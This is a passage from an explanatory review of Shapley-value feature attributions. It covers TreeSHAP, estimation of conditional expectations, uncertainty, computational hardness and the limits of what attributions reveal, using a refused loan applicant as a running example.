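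Aanes avoids sampling in one special case, where v comes from a separate linear regression for each subset of features. These regressions all use parts of the same matrix, so a computer can solve them together as one large system of equations whose coefficients are mostly zero. This took 1.1 minutes instead of 131 on the life-expectancy data. On the simulated data it took 2.2 minutes, longer than the 6.5 seconds that *shapr* needed for its 200 subsets. With more than about 21 features, the computer ran out of its 64 GB of memory.

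These errors come only from the choice of subsets. Aanes estimated v with the same kind of regression on both sides of the comparison, so the table would not show an error in v itself.

### Linear models

If the model is linear, marginal Shapley values can be computed without evaluating subsets of features. Each attribution is the feature's weight times the feature's value minus its average, so the software only has to compute M averages. This also holds when the features are dependent, because overwriting one feature changes only its own term.

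The attributions should be added to the average prediction, not to the intercept, which Lundberg and Lee print as the starting value. In the additive version of the loan model, 0.10 + 0.10A + 0.20B, adding the applicant's attributions of 0.05 and 0.10 to the average prediction of 0.25 gives her predicted risk of 0.40. Adding them to the intercept of 0.10 gives only 0.25.

### TreeSHAP

For decision trees and ensembles of them, *Explainable AI for Trees* replaces sampling with an exact calculation, TreeSHAP. It makes use of the fact that a tree has only as many different outputs as it has leaves. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, write the value function as

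v(S) = Σ_ℓ q_ℓ(S) × w_ℓ,

where w_ℓ is the prediction at leaf ℓ and q_ℓ(S) is the probability of ending up there when we know only the features in S. The Shapley value preserves sums, so we can work out the attributions for each leaf separately and add them up. For a forest, we then do the same over the trees.

The original version of the algorithm is path-dependent. When the tree tests a known feature, we follow the applicant's branch. When it tests an unknown feature, we follow both branches and weight each by the share of training cases that took it. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of one factor for each feature on the path to it.

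In the tree that splits on income first, the probability of reaching the leaf for applicants with both problems is the product of two factors. The income factor is 1 if income is known and 0.5 if it is unknown. The missed-payment factor is 1 if the missed payment is known and 0.8 if it is unknown, because 80% of the cases that reach this test take the branch to this leaf. The probability is therefore 0.4 with nothing known, 0.8 with income known, 0.5 with the missed payment known, and 1 with both known. Averaged over the two orders, income raises it by 0.45 and the missed payment by 0.15. The leaf's prediction is 0.80, so it contributes 0.36 to income's attribution and 0.12 to the missed payment's. The other three leaves add −0.10 for income and +0.01 for the missed payment, for totals of 0.26 and 0.13.

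A path with d features still has 2^d subsets, but the Shapley weights depend only on a subset's size. It is therefore enough to find, for each size, the sum of the products over all subsets of that size. Multiplying out one bracket per feature gives these sums directly:

(0.5 + y)(0.8 + y) = 0.4 + 1.3y + y².

The coefficients are the sums for subsets with no known features (0.4), one (0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3) and two (1). Dividing out a feature's bracket leaves the sums for subsets without that feature. The work for a path grows roughly with d² instead of 2^d, so the running time for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D is on the order of TLD². For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and depth 6, that is about 230,000 basic steps. Checking all 6,400 leaves for every subset of 20 features would take almost 7 billion.

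### What the tree's structure changes

The path-dependent version doesn't compute conditional Shapley values, although its use of training cases makes it appear to. In the tree that splits on income first, when only the income is known, it gives 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.68, the correct conditional expectation. When only the missed payment is known, it gives 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55 instead of 0.70. This value is wrong because the method gives each branch of the income split half the weight, even though people who missed a payment are more likely to have an unstable income.

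If the tree splits on missed payments first, the errors are the other way round. The expectations are 0.70 for the missed payment and 0.50 for income, so the same model gets a different explanation:

| Method | Income first in the tree: income, payment | Payment first in the tree: income, payment |
|---|---|---|
| Saabas's method | 0.27, 0.12 | 0.10, 0.29 |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | 0.26, 0.13 | 0.095, 0.295 |
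| TreeSHAP, interventional | 0.17, 0.22 | 0.17, 0.22 |
| Exact conditional values | 0.185, 0.205 | 0.185, 0.205 |

The path-dependent numbers here hardly differ from Saabas's, even though averaging over orders was meant to remove the effect of the order of the splits. The path-dependent numbers equal the causal Shapley values if we assume that the feature at the top of the tree causes the other. But a training algorithm puts a feature at the top because it predicts well, so in general the numbers don't have this causal meaning.

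The interventional version computes marginal values and depends only on the tree's predictions. It compares the applicant with one reference person at a time. Reaching a given leaf requires some features to take the applicant's value and others to take the reference person's. If a features need the applicant's value and b need the reference person's, the leaf adds its prediction times (a − 1)!b!/(a + b)! to the attribution of each feature in the first group, and subtracts its prediction times a!(b − 1)!/(a + b)! from that of each feature in the second. When the applicant is compared with a person who has neither problem, the four leaves give income an attribution of 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.30, the same as before. The running time grows with the number of reference people, so users often keep that number small.

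The interventional version, which Gnasso describes as the default in recent releases, requires reference data. If the user supplies none, the SHAP package uses the path-dependent version instead. Two analysts who run the same software on the same forest can therefore get different attributions if only one of them supplies the optional reference data.

### Estimating conditional expectations

Conditional values need an estimate of v(S) that accounts for the dependence between features. Counting exact matches works for two yes-or-no features but not for continuous ones, so the lender has to model either how the features vary together or how the predictions depend on the known features.

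Aas and colleagues proposed three ways of modelling the features. The Gaussian method assumes that they follow a multivariate normal distribution. If two standardised features have correlation ρ and the first is known to be x, the second has mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². The computer draws values from this distribution, runs the model on them and averages the predictions. The copula method first converts each feature to a normal scale by its rank, draws values there and converts them back, so it assumes normality only for the dependence between features. The empirical method uses the real records but gives more weight to those that resemble the applicant on the known features. It works less well when many features are known, because few records then resemble her.

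Other methods learn the distribution without assuming its form. One fits a decision tree for each subset and draws from the records in the applicant's leaf. Another, VAEAC, trains a single neural network to fill in any combination of missing features.

A regression of the model's predictions on the known features estimates the conditional expectation directly, without estimating the distribution, because the conditional expectation minimises the squared error. The lender can fit a separate regression for each subset of features, or a single regression for all subsets with an extra input for each feature that shows whether it is missing. However, the single regression needs a copy of every record for each subset. For 30,000 census records with 14 features, that makes more than 491 million rows, and Olsen and colleagues ran out of memory.

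They compared these methods on simulated data with eight normally distributed features, for which they could compute the true values. With independent features, plain marginal averaging was among the best methods, as expected. With dependent features, the Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate, except on the simplest linear model, where separate linear regressions did best. This test favored the Gaussian method because the features were normally distributed, as it assumes. When they switched to a skewed distribution with heavy tails, a method that assumed that distribution came first, VAEAC generally came second, and the Gaussian method got worse.

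Nobody knows the true v(S) for real data, so Olsen and colleagues measured how well each estimate of it predicts the model's full output, averaged over all subsets. The mean squared error equals the squared distance from the true v(S) plus a constant that is the same for every method. A lower error therefore means a better estimate, but even the lowest possible error isn't zero, and errors aren't comparable across datasets.

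| Method | Abalone age | Diabetes | Wine quality | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal averaging | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Copula | 1.22 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Empirical | 1.54 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Linear regression | 1.68 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Projection pursuit regression | 1.17 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
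| Random forest | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Boosted trees | 1.19 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |

The last four rows show methods that fit a separate regression for each subset. On every dataset, the regression of the same type as the model has the best score or ties for it: projection pursuit (a sum of curves, each applied to a weighted combination of features) for the abalones, a linear model for diabetes, a random forest for wine and boosted trees for the census. Marginal averaging does worst by far on the abalone measurements, which have an average correlation of 0.89. Its score is a fair criticism only if the goal is to estimate conditional values, because marginal averaging estimates a different quantity.

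Speed varied even more than accuracy. For 250 predictions of a simulated model with eight features, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes of processor time, almost all of it spent running the model. Separate linear regressions took half a second, projection pursuit 100 seconds, random forests 59 minutes and one of the neural networks nearly 14 hours. The regression methods spend most of their time on training, which happens only once. Once trained, projection pursuit explained all 250 predictions in about half a second, while the Gaussian method took nine seconds per prediction.

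Small improvements can require much more processor time. On the census data, the boosted trees scored 0.026 after 35 days of processor time and the random forests scored 0.027 after 98 days, while VAEAC scored 0.027 after five and a half days. A bank that explains thousands of decisions a day might accept a long training run to get fast explanations afterwards, but someone with a single case to explain would not.

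### How uncertain the numbers are

An attribution such as 0.185 for income usually comes without an error margin, even if the software estimated it from a sample of subsets and a guess at the distribution. The bootstrap in *shapr* measures only the error from sampling subsets. In the first of the 2026 papers, Aanes proposes two new bootstrap methods for the same purpose and stresses that the true variance should be fairly small because the number of subsets is finite. This calculation treats the estimates of v as fixed, so if the Gaussian assumption is wrong, more subsets will narrow the error bars without making the attributions more accurate.

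Gnasso corrects for the error in estimating v, but for a feature's importance across a whole population. That importance depends on the squared difference between f(x) and v(S), which sampling inflates on average. When only the refused applicant's income is known, the true squared difference is (0.80 − 0.68)² = 0.0144. The predictions in her subgroup have a variance of 0.0576, so estimating v from 20 draws adds 0.0576/20 = 0.0029 on average, or 20%. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, computes the difference from each half, and multiplies the two differences. The errors of the two halves are independent, so the product is correct on average.

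Gnasso's 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of 100 simulated datasets of 500 records each, depending on the feature. The simulated features were normally distributed, as the method assumed. If the method makes a wrong assumption about the dependence between features, the intervals can converge on the wrong value. They also don't apply to the attributions for one applicant. According to Gnasso, as of 2026 neither *shapr* nor xplainfi provided intervals with proven coverage for the conditional importances they report.

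The model is also uncertain. Zhu and colleagues calculate how much a tree's attributions could change if a few more training cases with unknown outcomes were added. If a leaf has 60 cases, 20 of them defaults, one more case could change its prediction to anything between 20/61 and 21/61. The user chooses the number of extra cases, and the method finds the lowest and highest attribution over all ways to distribute them among the leaves. This is fast because attributions are linear in the leaf predictions.

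Suppose the lender trained its tree on 100 applicants, with 40, 10, 10 and 40 in the four leaves. With five extra cases, the refused applicant's marginal attribution could be between 0.10 and 0.22 for income, and between 0.14 and 0.27 for the missed payment. If all five had an unstable income and no missed payment, and all five defaulted, income would get 0.22 and the missed payment 0.14, so the main reason for the refusal would change. These ranges are worst-case bounds, not confidence intervals. They also assume that the new cases wouldn't change the tree's splits.

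### When exact computation is possible

TreeSHAP computes exact values without going through all 2ⁿ subsets. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) identifies when such shortcuts exist. Its main theorem is that, when features are independent and take a limited number of values, computing the Shapley values for any model is as hard as computing its average prediction, up to a factor that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

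The average prediction is easy to compute from the attributions, because they sum to f(x) minus that average. Anyone who has the attributions and can run the model can subtract their sum from f(x).

The other direction uses the idea behind Owen's multilinear extension. Suppose the observer learns each feature with probability t, and a fraction p of the population shares the applicant's value for some feature. That feature takes the applicant's value with certainty if the observer learns it and with probability p otherwise, which gives an overall probability of p + t(1 − p). The expected value of v is therefore an ordinary average prediction, for a population in which the applicant's values are more common. This average is a polynomial in t, and 20 points determine a polynomial of degree 19. For a model with 20 yes-or-no features, it is enough to compute 40 averages per feature, or 800 in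 total, instead of v for more than a million subsets.

When features are independent, exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently whenever the average prediction can. This is true of linear regression and decision trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues also cite 2020 work by Arenas and co-authors, who found an efficient method for certain logical circuits. For logistic regression, and for neural networks that use the same S-shaped function, computing the average prediction is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. The result for logistic regression applies to probabilities. In log-odds the model is linear, so the simple formula for linear models gives the Shapley values directly.

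Conditional values are much harder to compute when features depend on each other. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that they are intractable even for trivial models if the features depend on each other only through a single common cause, the assumption behind the "naive Bayes" classifier. They are also #P-hard if the population is simply the list of records in a dataset. These results concern the worst case as the number of features grows, so a lender with ten features can still go through all 1,024 subsets.

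Users had pointed out online that the published path-dependent version of TreeSHAP did not compute the conditional expectations it was meant to. Van den Broeck and colleagues confirm this with an example. Their theorem for datasets also implies that no correction can make the algorithm exact for every tree and dataset while keeping its running time polynomial, unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. The interventional version avoids this difficulty because it overwrites features in each record and does not need to find the records that match the applicant.

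## What the attributions can and cannot tell a user: tests and proofs

People can draw wrong conclusions from attributions even when they are computed exactly. The refused applicant might take her marginal values, 0.17 for unstable income and 0.22 for the missed payment, as the amounts by which her predicted risk would fall if she fixed each problem. Both are far too low. The model's prediction falls from 0.80 to 0.30 if only her income becomes stable, and from 0.80 to 0.20 if only her payment record becomes clean.

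### Would changing the feature change the prediction?

The applicant's attributions at least have the right sign, but other attributions may not. Suppose another lender's model uses only the share of the credit limit that an applicant has drawn, and applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The predicted risk rises steadily from 0.10 at 0 to 0.50 at 0.8, then falls steadily to 0.40 at 1. An applicant at 0.9 has a predicted risk of 0.45. The average prediction is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.33, so her attribution is +0.12, even though drawing more of her limit would lower her predicted risk.

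Three other models show how little the +0.12 reveals. All four consist of straight lines between the values at 0, 0.8 and 1:

| Model | Risk at 0 | Risk at 0.8 | Risk at 0.9 | Risk at 1 | Average | Attribution at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 | +0.12 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.61 | −0.16 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.33 | +0.12 |

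Models A, B and C are identical between 0.8 and 1, but their attributions are positive, zero and negative, respectively. Model D has the same attribution as model A, even though drawing more of the limit raises the risk in D and lowers it in A.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. They imagine a user who sees only the attributions and must choose between two hypotheses about how the output responds to a feature near its current value, for example that it rises or that it falls. The test's specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Each is the worst case, meaning the lowest probability over all models that fit the true hypothesis.

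The theorem applies to attribution methods that satisfy completeness (efficiency) and linearity. Linearity here means that in an additive model, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own term. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy both properties. Conditional Shapley values can violate linearity when features are dependent, as they did in the additive version of the loan model, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. However, they give the same attributions as marginal values in the four one-feature models above.

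There are also two assumptions about the setting. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the reference inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the individual with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Under these assumptions, every test that uses only the attributions satisfies

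specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such test is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof works like the table. We can leave a model unchanged near the applicant and change it elsewhere until the average prediction has any value we like. By completeness, the attribution must then change with the average. So for any two local behaviours, we can find two models that behave in those ways near the applicant but have the same attribution, as A and D do.

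The theorem concerns the worst case, so a test that fails there could still work for most of the models that banks use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at average performance. They take the functions ax^n − x at x = 1, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. The printed result omits a condition. It holds if the reference inputs average zero, but if n = 2 and every reference input is 0.8, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

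Their experiments are better evidence about trained models. They used five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and abalone ages, and three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the right answers, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. They checked whether the attribution's sign and size predicted which direction of change was better, and whether its size alone predicted how strongly the output responded.

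SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simple gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. The results were similar whether the feature moved by 1% or 50% of its range, so the small neighbourhood alone doesn't explain the failure. All the models were neural networks, so these experiments don't show how well SHAP would do on tree ensembles, which lenders often use.

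The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no features, but attributions can mislead there too. In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee use a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if she has both, and 0 if she has neither. Compared with a healthy person, the first symptom adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so for a patient with both, each symptom gets an average of (5 − 3)/2 = +1 over the two orders. If she recovered from one of them, her score would rise from 2 to 5.

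### Questions that the model can answer directly

The theorem does not apply to some simple models because they cannot curve. In a linear model, a user who knows how far a feature's value is from its average can work out the feature's weight from its attribution. The bound from Taimeskhanov and Garreau implies that this is approximately true of nearly linear models too.

The gradient is reliable for small enough changes. In model A, the slope at 0.9 is −0.5, which correctly shows that drawing slightly more would lower the predicted risk. But it would mislead an applicant who planned to pay off her whole balance, because her predicted risk would first rise from 0.45 to 0.50 and then fall to 0.10.

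The most dependable way to find out what the model would predict for different inputs is to run it on them. The refused applicant has two yes-or-no features, so three runs cover every other combination. With continuous features, the user also needs a limit on how fast the output can change, because otherwise it could spike between the tested values.

Bilodeau and colleagues estimate how many model runs it takes to test whether changing a group of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. They assume that the output never changes faster than the input. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, so it helps to test only a few specific changes.

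### Does a zero mean that the feature is irrelevant?

Bilodeau and colleagues describe a 2021 study of cancer trials in which researchers calculated Shapley values for the rules on who may take part. The researchers concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on survival in the trial. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly apply to a rule that a trial either has or lacks, but the conclusion is still unsafe because positive and negative steps can cancel. If the sickness score were 0 for a patient with both symptoms, each symptom would get (5 − 5)/2 = 0, although losing either one would raise the score to 5.

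Conversely, a feature with a large value may not matter for the result. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) test for this in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, using a definition of relevance from logic. They look for the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

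Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present, and 0 otherwise. It therefore outputs 0 for an individual with none of the four features. The absence of features 2, 3 and 4 guarantees this output whether or not feature 1 is present, and no other minimal set of feature values does. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value is +0.1719, larger in magnitude than the −0.1198 that each relevant feature gets.

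Feature 1 gets this value because learning that it is absent raises the expected output. If all combinations are equally common, the expectation rises from the average of 3/16 to 3/8, since the output can be 1 only when feature 1 is absent. If the other three features are already known to be absent, the output must be 0, and learning about feature 1 changes nothing. The Shapley value averages over both situations, while the logical definition depends only on what is enough to determine the output.

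Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, with 16 possible inputs each. Most of the percentages they emphasise count a function if the problem occurs for at least one of its inputs. Dividing their case counts by all 1,048,544 predictions gives lower figures:

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
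| An irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The list of all possible functions includes many that training is unlikely to produce, so neither column shows how often the problems occur in practice. But the zeros for relevant features contradict Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 claim that the attributions would reflect any effect a feature might have on the output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

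*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) claims that Shapley values will necessarily give misleading information about the relative importance of features. This conclusion depends on the paper's definition of relevance. Suppose the bank refuses only applicants who have both an unstable income and a missed payment. An applicant with a stable income and a missed payment is certain to be accepted because of her income, so the missed payment is logically irrelevant under that definition. Its marginal Shapley value is still +0.05 towards refusal, because 50% of applicants would be refused if everyone had missed a payment, compared with 40% now. Most people would probably agree that the missed payment counts against her, even though it doesn't change the decision.

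Critics have suggested that relevance and attribution may measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that a feature can have the largest value even if it plays no part in any logical explanation and doesn't help change the output through a small alteration to the input. This is a good reason not to call the attribution a measure of what decided the outcome, but it doesn't show that the attribution is wrong about how the expected output changes, which is what it is defined to measure.

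The ranking in the example also depends on how common each feature is. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024), like the earlier paper, assumes that all combinations are equally common. If only 5% of individuals had feature 1, an observer would learn very little from its absence, and its value would drop to 0.017 while the other three features got −0.124 each. Feature 1 has the largest value only if more than about 35% of individuals have it. Logical relevance doesn't depend on the population, so no single population can make the two measures agree for every model.

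One way to make Shapley values consistent with logical relevance is to change the value function. Let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so the feature gets zero by the dummy property. In the decision tree, feature 1 then gets zero and the others get 1/3 each. But these scores no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, and they give a combination that never occurs as much weight as a common one.

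For a model that predicts a number, someone also has to decide which outputs count as the same. Marques-Silva treats two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.45 around the refused applicant's 0.80, both problems are needed to guarantee the output, so both are relevant. With 0.55, the missed payment alone is enough, so income is irrelevant. With 0.65, either problem alone is enough, so income is relevant again.

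In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) propose that researchers state what kind of irrelevance a zero score is meant to represent. A feature may be irrelevant because the model never uses it, because it has no statistical association with the outcome, because the best possible predictions are just as good without it, or because changing it in the real world would not affect the outcome. They also distinguish the kind of irrelevance a method is meant to detect from the kind a zero score actually establishes.

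The difference matters for fairness. In the loan model that used only missed payments, income has a marginal value of zero, but the average predicted risk is 0.58 for applicants with an unstable income and 0.22 for the rest. If income were a protected characteristic, the model would fail demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires predictions to be statistically independent of that characteristic.

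### Do people divide the credit in the same way?

Lundberg and Lee argued that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. To test this, they asked 30 paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. The Shapley values are 1 for fever and 1 for cough.

Another 52 people heard a story about three men who were paid according to the best score any of them got on a set of questions. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they won $5. The first two men could each have earned $4 alone, so the Shapley value splits that amount between them and gives the remaining dollar to the first man. They get $3 and $2, and the third gets nothing. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the numbers from LIME or DeepLIFT.

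This is modest support for the Shapley value, because the study reports the most common answer in each group but not how many people gave it. Both stories also have an obvious starting point of zero and no correlated features, so they don't test how to average over unknown features or which population to use. Other divisions of the prize are defensible too. For example, Integrated Gradients would give all $5 to the first man, because his score is the highest at every point on the line from zero.

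Agreement about credit also doesn't show that people understand what would happen if something changed. Someone who gives each symptom +1 may not realise that curing one of them raises the score. The studies cannot show whether such explanations improve decisions, because the participants had no decisions to make with them. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Elizabeth Kumar and co-authors published simple examples in 2020 in which exact SHAP values conflict with human intuition.

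### Do different methods agree?

If several methods gave the same ranking, a user might feel safer relying on it. Sarpong and Commey write that Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. This figure needs checking against the original study. Bilodeau's group proved an impossibility theorem, which shows that methods with two particular properties can't reliably reveal how a model behaves. In the passage that reports the correlation, Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once.

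We should expect some disagreement because the methods answer different questions. For the refused applicant, marginal values rank the missed payment first, while causal values rank income first if unstable income leads to missed payments. Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct. That is reasonable when the purpose of the explanation hasn't been specified. But if the applicant asks what the model would predict if her income were stable, the correct answer is 0.30, and we can judge the methods by how well they help her find it.

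Agreement between methods can also be falsely reassuring. In model A, the Shapley value for the applicant at 0.9 is +0.12, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives +0.35. Both are positive, although drawing more of her limit would lower her predicted risk. Methods that share the same axioms can mislead in the same way. Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite earlier findings that several popular methods behave much like the gradient multiplied by the input on deep neural networks, and that this product tends to highlight edges in images regardless of what the network has learned.

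### Finding faults in models and data

Attributions are more useful when someone can check them and a wrong one does little harm. A developer who sees a large value for a watermark on an X-ray can remove the watermark and run the model again. If the prediction doesn't change, she has lost a few minutes, but an applicant misled by an attribution could spend two years improving the wrong feature.

An exact marginal value other than zero proves that the model's output depends on the feature for at least some inputs, because an unused feature always gets zero. Such a value can therefore show that a credit model uses a customer number that should carry no information, or a field that staff fill in only after a default. The developer still has to find out where in the model the dependence occurs and whether it affects many predictions.

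The conclusion doesn't work in reverse, and it doesn't hold for conditional values. Estimation error can also make it fail, since a regression on a sample of subsets can give an unused feature a small nonzero value by chance. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method always gives such a feature zero, because both runs of the model produce the same output.

Researchers can test an attribution method by damaging the model. If they replace a network's learned weights with random ones, an explanation of what it has learned should change. Raskutti and colleagues mention that Julius Adebayo and co-authors found methods for images that failed checks of this kind, because their output was insensitive to the model or to its training labels. Someone can also build a model that behaves badly but produces harmless-looking attributions, so attributions aren't enough to show that a model behaves well when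 its supplier has a reason to hide something.

### Explanation cards and reporting checklists

Most of these mistakes come from reading too much into the numbers, so some researchers want the provider to state which conclusions are safe. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each explanation a card that describes how far the explanation can be trusted. In its main example, a doctor uses a model to predict chronic heart disease, and the SHAP value of age for a 43-year-old patient is −0.22.

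The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar SHAP values. She can check this for age with a dependence plot, which plots many patients' SHAP values for age against their ages. In one model, most patients aged around 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1. In another, even patients of nearly the same age have values with opposite signs.

She might also notice that the SHAP values of age are zero at 53 and conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were ten years older, or that the risk generally rises with age. Günther and colleagues show a model for which both conclusions are wrong. The SHAP values of age rise with age, but the patient's predicted risk falls when his age increases and everything else stays fixed. The plot shows only the SHAP value of age, but changing age can also change the SHAP values of the other features.

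The loan model shows this effect. If the refused applicant's income were stable, income's marginal value would fall by 0.40, from +0.17 to −0.23, but her predicted risk would fall by 0.50. The other 0.10 comes from the missed payment, whose value would drop from 0.22 to 0.12 even though her payment record is the same. In the heart model, the other features' values change enough to reverse the direction of the change in the prediction.

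Additive models are the exception because each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, so the dependence plot shows exactly how the prediction changes. Günther and colleagues prove a local version of this result. Suppose that within a group of similar patients, the variance remaining in each SHAP value after accounting for its own feature is at most ε. With d features, an additive model can then match the original in that group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. This guarantee is weak when there are many features. With ten features and a remaining standard deviation of 0.01 in each value, the typical error could be as large as 0.1.

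To make the card for the heart patient, the provider takes his 50 nearest neighbours in the data and marks out the region they cover. The card plots their SHAP values for each feature, with a curve through them. The provider then varies the age of every patient in the region and draws two dotted lines around the smallest and largest changes in the prediction. If the lines are close to the curve, the doctor can use the curve as an approximate guide to how age affects the prediction, but if they are far apart, the card includes a warning against this.

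The dotted lines come from running the model on altered inputs, much as Bilodeau's group recommends. They would be informative without the SHAP values, so a doctor who only wants to know the effect of age might prefer to see them alone. Unlike the lines, the SHAP values show how this patient's prediction differs from the average.

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for a refused loan applicant, using German credit data and a decision tree. Instead of listing attributions, the card tells her that opening a savings account and saving 100 Deutschmarks would reverse the decision. It adds that saving more would also work as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and warns that other changes, such as a new job, could alter the result. This answers her question more directly than a list of contributions, but it describes only the current model, which the bank may replace before she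 reapplies.

Cards like this might help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. After recent amendments, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into certain regulated products. The technical standards that will guide companies are still in development, so it isn't clear whether an explanation card would be enough.

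Sarpong and Commey propose a related checklist for researchers, with ten items for studies that report attributions. It is meant to make them disclose the assumptions behind their numbers, such as the value function and the reference population. For the refused applicant, the bank could briefly disclose that the values are exact marginal Shapley values, that the comparison is with all applicants, and that the output is a probability. Anyone with the model and the applicant data could then reproduce the 0.17 and 0.22. But the applicant could still mistake them for the effect of fixing each problem, unless the bank also told her that a stable income alone would lower the prediction to 0.30.
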